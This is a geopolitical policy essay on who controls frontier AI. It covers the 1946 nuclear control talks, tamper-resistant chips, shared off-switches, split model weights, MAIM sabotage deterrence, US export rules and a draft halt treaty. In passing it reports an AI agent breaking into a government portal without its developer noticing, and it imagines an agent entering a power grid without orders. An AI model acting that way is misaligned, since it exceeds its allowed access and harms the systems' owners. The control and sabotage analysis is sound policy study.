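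The advisers proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, which it would spread among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize the plants on its territory. Other governments would notice, and they would have time to respond and plants on their own territory.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American offer to the UN. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an authority along these lines, and added that it must be able to punish violators. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and get rid of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

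Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put disarmament first. States would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, destroy their existing stocks within three months and pass domestic laws to punish violations. The Soviet Union had three main objections to Baruch's plan.

Inspection would have let foreigners search the whole Soviet Union for uranium and oversee an important part of its industry, which Soviet officials called interference in their internal affairs. It would also have revealed where military factories were, information that American bombers could have used at the time.

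The timing favoured the Americans. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and admit the authority's staff early, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. If the process had broken down halfway, the Americans would have had both the bombs and a much better map of targets in the Soviet Union. But if the United States had disarmed first, as Gromyko wanted, it would have had no assurance that the Soviet Union would later let inspectors in.

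The veto mattered because the Soviet Union was in a small minority at the UN in 1946. Without the veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have found Moscow in breach of the rules and authorised punishment, even war.

On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. In 1947 Moscow offered to accept regular inspection of declared plants but still refused international ownership, and Western governments thought the offer too weak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

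Historians disagree about whether the United States meant its offer seriously. Some think it was extraordinary for a state to offer to give up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon. Others think Baruch's conditions were so favourable to Washington that they were effectively a way to keep the monopoly. Truman told Baruch privately that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm, and the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks.

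They also dispute whether a better offer could have succeeded. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who had overseen Lilienthal's group, thought Baruch's attack on the veto was a mistake because it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted his own bomb and was unlikely to give it up for any plan the Americans might have offered. The order of events supports him, although it can't show what Stalin would have done if the United States had offered to disarm sooner.

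The country with the lead in frontier AI would have to admit most of the inspectors. In 1946, by contrast, the Americans wanted to inspect the Soviet Union. A German or Indian government that wants to inspect American data centres has little of its own to hide, so the most likely objection is that the United States wants to protect its own secrets. The timing problem would be much the same as in 1946. If the host promised to share control once a monitoring system was ready, other states would have to wait while its lead grew. But a host that gave up control earlier couldn't be sure that nobody else was secretly training a competing model.

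Lilienthal's advisers wanted an international authority to run nuclear plants itself because they didn't think inspectors could catch everything. The same reasoning supports a jointly owned AI project whose members have votes. But the host country's police could still occupy the project's buildings, so some researchers want to build limits on the machines' use into the machines themselves.

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

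Aarne and Petrie's work on verifiable AI chips describes hardware that would enforce rules several states had agreed on:

1. A small separate processor sits beside each AI chip and monitors its work, for example by counting calculations or checking which other chips it is connected to.
2. If the work would break a rule, the separate processor blocks it.
3. The rules can change only when enough of the participating states approve the new version with their own digital keys.
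4. A tamper-resistant casing surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, the device erases the keys it needs to run.

With such chips, a treaty could cap the size of training runs without inspectors seeing a company's data. States could also require a new vote before anyone trained a larger model. Even if the host's police occupied the data centre, the chips would still enforce these rules.

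Some of the technology for inspection and shared oversight already exists. Since 2022, Nvidia has sold AI chips that can encrypt the data they process and send a remote user signed proof of how they are set up. This protects a bank's data from a prying data-centre employee, but a government that holds the chips is a much stronger opponent. In October 2025, university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secret keys from a server's memory and fake this kind of proof. The attack required physical access to the server, which a host state always has.

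Nobody has shown a casing that would withstand a major state's laboratories for years. The participating governments would also have to trust that the chip's designer had not built in a backdoor. They could take apart a random sample of chips, but a modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and finding a few altered ones is very difficult. Even if the design worked, it would cover only new chips. The five American developers in Epoch AI's count were already using chips equivalent to about six million H100s in December 2025, and none of those chips has such a casing.

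### Switches that several states hold

An off-switch is simpler to build than a chip that can recognise forbidden work. Similar controls already exist elsewhere in the supply chain. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

To give foreign governments an off switch, a data centre's chips could be made to stop unless they receive a fresh approval every day, signed with keys held in several countries. This would be safer than a switch that waits for a "stop" message, because the host could not keep the chips running by cutting the cable. Engineers can already build the messages and signatures, but the chips would also need a casing that stopped the host from removing the check. No frontier data centre is known to give foreign governments such a switch.

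The states would have to decide how many of them could stop the system together. Suppose eight partners each have a 5% chance in a given year of wanting to use the switch for a bad reason, such as an unrelated trade dispute. If the host seized the system, each would have a 50% chance of being brave enough to act. With invented numbers like these, and if each partner decides independently, the results are:

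| Partners needed to stop the system | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 64% |

Requiring two or three partners to act together looks much better than giving each its own switch. But allies that all depend on the host for their defence wouldn't decide independently, so these figures would overstate the reliability of a switch held only by them. Including a state such as Brazil that doesn't need American protection would help.

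Partners can also get a crude off switch by hosting data centres, because they can cut the electricity without any special chips. MacAskill's plan for a joint project would put half the data centres outside the United States. Shutting those down would slow a seizure of control but not prevent it, because the American half would keep running.

An off-switch can't keep a service running, whatever its design. Suppose Washington cut off Indian users, and India held one of the keys to the switch. India could threaten to stop the system for everyone, which might persuade Washington to back down. But carrying out the threat would shut down hospitals in countries that had done nothing wrong, and it would not restore India's access. A copy of the model on Indian chips would have kept working.

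### Dividing the weights

States can also divide control of the model. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover it. In a simplified version, the secret is 12, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The line rises by 5 at each step, and three countries each receive one of its next three heights, 17, 22 and 27. Any two countries can draw the line and find 12, but one country can't, because lines through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and modular arithmetic, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the secret.

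Governments could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among themselves. Companies already split valuable keys this way, and states have accepted a physical equivalent. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed keys from both a British and an American officer.

Divided keys protect a stored model well, but once it runs, that protection depends on the chips. The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the building might copy them from memory. The host could take part in one approved session, keep a copy and then run the model without its partners.

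The partners could divide the model's weights between countries so that none ever holds all of them. A language model passes each request through many layers of calculations, so half the layers could run in Virginia and the other half in the Netherlands. But the model writes its answer in small pieces, each about a word or less, and every piece would have to cross the Atlantic and back before the next could begin. At 80 milliseconds a round trip, one user would get at most 12 or 13 pieces a second, which is tolerable for a conversation but slow for an agent working through a large program. The distance would hamper training much more. The host could also try to train a replacement for the missing half, probably for much less than a whole new model would cost.

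Secure multi-party computation is a stronger method, in which several computers run a model together without any of them having access to its weights. Researchers have run small language models this way, but it is still far too slow for a frontier model with millions of users.

| Technique | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-enforcing chips | Chips that can give signed proof of how they are set up | A casing that resists a state, and rules that change only by joint approval |
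| Shared off-switches | Remote disabling of some chip-making machines, and local control of electricity | A frontier data centre that stops unless several states approve its work each day |
| Divided weights | Split encryption keys | A frontier model that runs fast without any one state being able to copy it |

These controls could restrain the host only after it accepted them, and it is most likely to accept them while it still needs something from its partners. Taiwan and the Netherlands could, in principle, use their position in the chip supply chain to insist on tamper-resistant casings, but Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Both governments would also need a tested design for the casings, which nobody has yet.

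## Would a rival great power accept another's lead?

Shared votes and off-switches are meant for states that might join the leader's project. The United States is unlikely to invite China, which can build systems near the frontier by itself. China therefore has to decide whether it can accept an American lead, and what it would do if that lead seemed likely to become permanent.

### What Beijing says and what it pays for

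In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed the organisation that became WAICO. Neither text includes a promise that China would hold back if it took the lead. A Chinese government plan from 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

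China's spending suggests that it hasn't accepted another country's lead but isn't in an all-out race either. In May 2024 the state set up its third semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The two commitments total about $100 billion over several years, while five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

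Chinese companies have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best that Washington licenses them to buy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would want every chip it could get. Beijing seems more worried about depending on American chips for the next twenty years. But Chinese developers still smuggle and rent American chips, so they haven't given up on the current race.

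### How a rival could respond

Imagine that Chinese intelligence expects an American company to finish, within two years, a system that could cripple China's economy and armed forces. Beijing would have six broad options:

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | The lead will be short, or the leader can't use it to conquer or coerce | There may be no second chance if this is wrong |
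| Race | The gap can close before the lead becomes decisive | Less time for safety work |
| Steal the model | The thief has enough chips to run it | A newer model soon makes it obsolete |
| Sabotage the project | The attacker can find it, delay it and avoid open war | The victim recovers or retaliates |
| Go to war | Waiting looks even worse, and fighting can still prevent the outcome | Nuclear retaliation |
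| Agree in advance | Both sides fear the outcome and can check on each other | One side cheats |

States can combine these responses. The Soviet Union lived under an American nuclear monopoly for four years without going to war, but during that time Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and his spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb. It is rarer for a state to truly acquiesce. Soviet leaders let their empire and then their state dissolve between 1989 and 1991 without fighting the West, partly because their nuclear weapons made an invasion very unlikely.

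Racing is tempting because it needs no cooperation and looks like ordinary industrial policy, but each government may accept a high risk of losing control of its AI rather than fall behind. In 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10% or more.

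Stolen weights would give China one model but not the research team or the computers needed to build the next one. Distillation is easier than breaking into a company's servers because it needs only the model's answers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had stopped unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Copying keeps a follower close but can't put it ahead, and it stops working if the leader keeps its best system private.

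A calculation with invented numbers shows when an attack would be rational. Suppose covert sabotage has a 40% chance of stopping the project and a 2% chance of starting a war, while a missile strike has an 80% chance of stopping it and a 30% chance of starting a war. The lagging state should attack only if the project, left alone, is likely enough to let the leader dominate it. The last two columns give the lowest probability at which attacking is worthwhile:

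| Cost of being dominated | Cost of war | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 17% | Never |
| 100 | 300 | 15% | Never |

In the first row, sabotage carries an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40 if domination is certain, so it is worthwhile once domination is at least 5% likely. The example assumes a stopped project never resumes. If sabotage only delayed the project by a year, its benefit would be smaller and the attacker would have to keep taking the risk. Even so, a government that would never bomb an American data centre might try to corrupt a training run.

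War might start over Taiwan rather than at a data centre. A Chinese blockade of the island could cut TSMC off from its American customers, though American companies would keep the millions of chips they already had. The blockade would also bring China and the United States close to a war that neither could limit to AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

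Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate others through AI because it expects them to disable its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a motive to attack whether the state lost control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which would put its rivals at its mercy. They think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, even without a treaty.

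They set out an escalation ladder, from the mildest response to the most dangerous:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and watch its buildings.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly steal the weights, spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Attackers openly delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
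5. The attacker strikes many sites or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper uses this reasoning against two other strategies. It expects a voluntary moratorium to fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It also opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) because China could see the project by satellite and would not wait for it to finish.

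For the threat to deter anyone, four conditions have to hold.

**Rivals must be able to detect the project.** Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, since an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a rival spy on most AI companies. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments mostly watch visible things such as chips and construction sites, while a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm. A rival could then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Spies inside a company would reduce this problem, but even the company may not fully know what its systems can do. OpenAI did not notice until August 2026 that its agent had broken into an Australian government portal in June.

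**Both sides must know where the red line is.** The paper's best candidate for this line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. For example, 10,000 copies of a system might each work 100 times faster than a human researcher. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that AI lacks the clear lines of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company can automate its research one task at a time. A rival might find no single step worth attacking, much as Fearon's weaker state found no single small concession worth fighting over.

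**The attacks must work.** Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no one can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground could take three to five times as long, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and give saboteurs years to get in. But a programme can survive the loss of its computers. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, destroying every chip OpenAI was using would have left the four other large American developers with more than 70% of the five companies' combined computing power. Backup copies of the model weights would probably survive too.

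**The victim must limit its retaliation.** Secret sabotage is the form of attack least likely to start a war, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and the victim may not realise it was attacked. But an attack can't deter a victim that doesn't know about it. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be unmistakable, and an American president would face enormous pressure to retaliate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt the nuclear comparison in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to do.

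In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics by arguing that MAIM doesn't have to copy nuclear deterrence exactly, that states can make the limits clearer over time, and that the alternatives are worse. The original paper had already suggested that governments could improve MAIM by announcing their escalation ladders, building data centres away from cities, and promising not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also proposed inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, to help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot.

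These measures would help, but most of them need the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. The theory is more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might try than as an argument that the result would be stable. Countries that host American data centres also have to worry about being attacked, because an attacker avoiding American soil might choose targets like the Gulf data centres that Iranian drones hit.

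### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on what would make such an attack likely. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the collection.

James Fearon's work on commitment problems explains why a declining state might fight early, but he sees less reason for a state falling behind in AI to do so. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop every missile fired in return. The leading state could never test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A lagging state could lose most of its economic and conventional military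 power and still be too dangerous to invade.

In the earlier calculation, this would reduce the loss from being dominated from 100 towards 30, a level at which a missile strike is never rational. But Fearon's argument applies less well to China than to Russia. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2024, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile, and China is still building up its submarine and mobile missile forces. Beijing could reasonably worry that its deterrent is not yet ready.

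Karl Mueller adds that political leaders act on what they believe about AI. If Beijing wrongly thought that an American system could find all its submarines, it might attack even though Fearon was right. Mueller considers three ways to prevent such an attack. The country ahead in AI can protect its data centres so that attacks look futile, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival with openness and shared technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Protection can also backfire, because the rival may see a buried data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance.

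The contributors also disagree about the speed of the AI race. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners. He also warns that a state would feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Brundage's warning seems more useful for the current race, because Kreps's argument depends on openness, which competition tends to reduce.

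None of this measures the chance of an attack. War looks unlikely while China remains months behind and can expect to catch up. It would become more likely if Beijing believed the next American system would make catching up impossible.

### Russia

Russia can't build frontier AI at anything like the American or Chinese scale, so it has less to gain from racing. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia has since joined WAICO as a founding member, which may get it Chinese help but makes it dependent on another great power.

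Russia's past behaviour suggests how it would respond to a threat to its nuclear weapons. After the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, Russia developed weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone that Putin presented in 2018. It didn't attack the American interceptors. Russia has several thousand warheads and experienced hackers, so it could respond to an American AI breakthrough by developing new weapons or sabotaging the project, even without a competing model.

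### The American rule on overseas data centres

The United States is trying to lengthen its lead. American export controls have long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop most of these rentals, and it took effect three days later.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. By one estimate, Chinese customers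 were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If the owner of a data centre in Norway later rents a large cluster to a Chinese developer, it needs a US licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that operators have 90 days to get a licence for some existing arrangements, though it isn't clear which ones qualify. Those that qualify must be licensed by 17 February 2027 to continue.

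According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), advanced chips shipped to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a US licence, even if the customer has no link to China. The US Commerce Department requires this because it thinks too many chips sent to these countries reach China without permission. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

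Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for shipping chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk also notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. This is weak evidence of diversion, since Nvidia has counted sales by billing location and says most of the chips billed to Singapore go elsewhere. Fedasiuk was less sure why Brazil was included, but suggested that its loose rules on disclosing who runs a company might be the reason.

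Some companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country restriction if they report every month. A Malaysian company building a data centre may therefore wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same country gets its chips. The rule also makes it harder for the five governments to have a fallback of their own, because they would need computers to run an open-weight model. Singapore is on the list even though it had committed to protecting American technology only the day before the announcement, when it signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. India, which has also signed the declaration, isn't on the list.

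The first effects on China may already be visible. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Lin reports that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt to its Ascend chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually make China harder to pressure.

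A longer American lead gives Beijing more to fear now and less to lose from future export controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing should avoid restricting rare earths again because that would destroy its trade truce with Washington. Fedasiuk thinks a strong response would also be awkward for China, which would be admitting how much its developers relied on foreign computing power. Xi's warm welcome for Donald Trump in Shenzhen that week is therefore poor evidence that China accepted the rule.

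### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

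On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power grid without orders, for example, Beijing could use an incident channel to explain what had happened before Washington treated it as an attack. But the dialogue's published aims don't include limits on how far either side can get ahead.

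When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

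United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the session went ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A lead under guarantees or a joint halt

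If the two governments negotiated about the lead itself, they could let one side stay ahead on conditions or agree that both would stop. In the first kind of deal, the United States would give the guarantees described earlier, promising not to threaten China's sovereignty or nuclear deterrent and perhaps sharing some of its models. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty of the second kind in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

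The draft treaty would give control to a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what researchers think was used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and require monitoring of much smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The coalition would stop research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition could act against it, using force as a last resort. This enforcement resembles MAIM, except that the treaty puts the limits in writing and the United States and China enforce them together.

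| | American lead under guarantees | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington gives up | Some uses of its lead | The chance to extend its lead |
| What Beijing gives up | The chance to lead, in most versions | The chance to lead |
| What Beijing has to trust | That a much stronger United States will keep its word | That inspectors will find secret American projects |
| If Washington breaks the deal | China may be too weak to respond | China may still be able to respond, if it finds out early |
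| If both lose the ability to control advanced AI | No protection | Avoided, if the halt holds |

China should prefer the halt, because it wouldn't have to rely on American goodwill after the balance of power had shifted. But it would be stopping while behind, and if the halt collapsed, American developers could restart with far more chips than their Chinese competitors. China might therefore demand more than a ban on training. To reduce the risk, the two sides could guard the chips jointly, or each could hold a switch that disables the other's chips.

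Washington would worry about hidden chips because smugglers have already brought so many into China. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would pass the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours. They would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷, the limit in MacAskill's plan, which would give inspectors more time to find them. At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, which explains why the draft treaty is concerned with such small clusters.

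The American government currently wants neither deal. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Trump would have more reason to accept a halt if he thought nobody could control superintelligence, since an American lead would then be worthless. Wang, who helped write the case for MAIM and now runs AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. His essay called for AI researchers to change course, but he didn't say Meta would stop.

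Other countries would have little say in either deal. Under a joint halt, Japan could keep using existing models and would no longer have to fear falling further behind, but it would have to trust Washington to consider its interests when bargaining with China. India and Brazil would lose the option of building a frontier model later. The coalition could offer them seats on its governing body and a share of the inspections. The two leaders would give up little by doing so, as long as both still wanted the halt to last.
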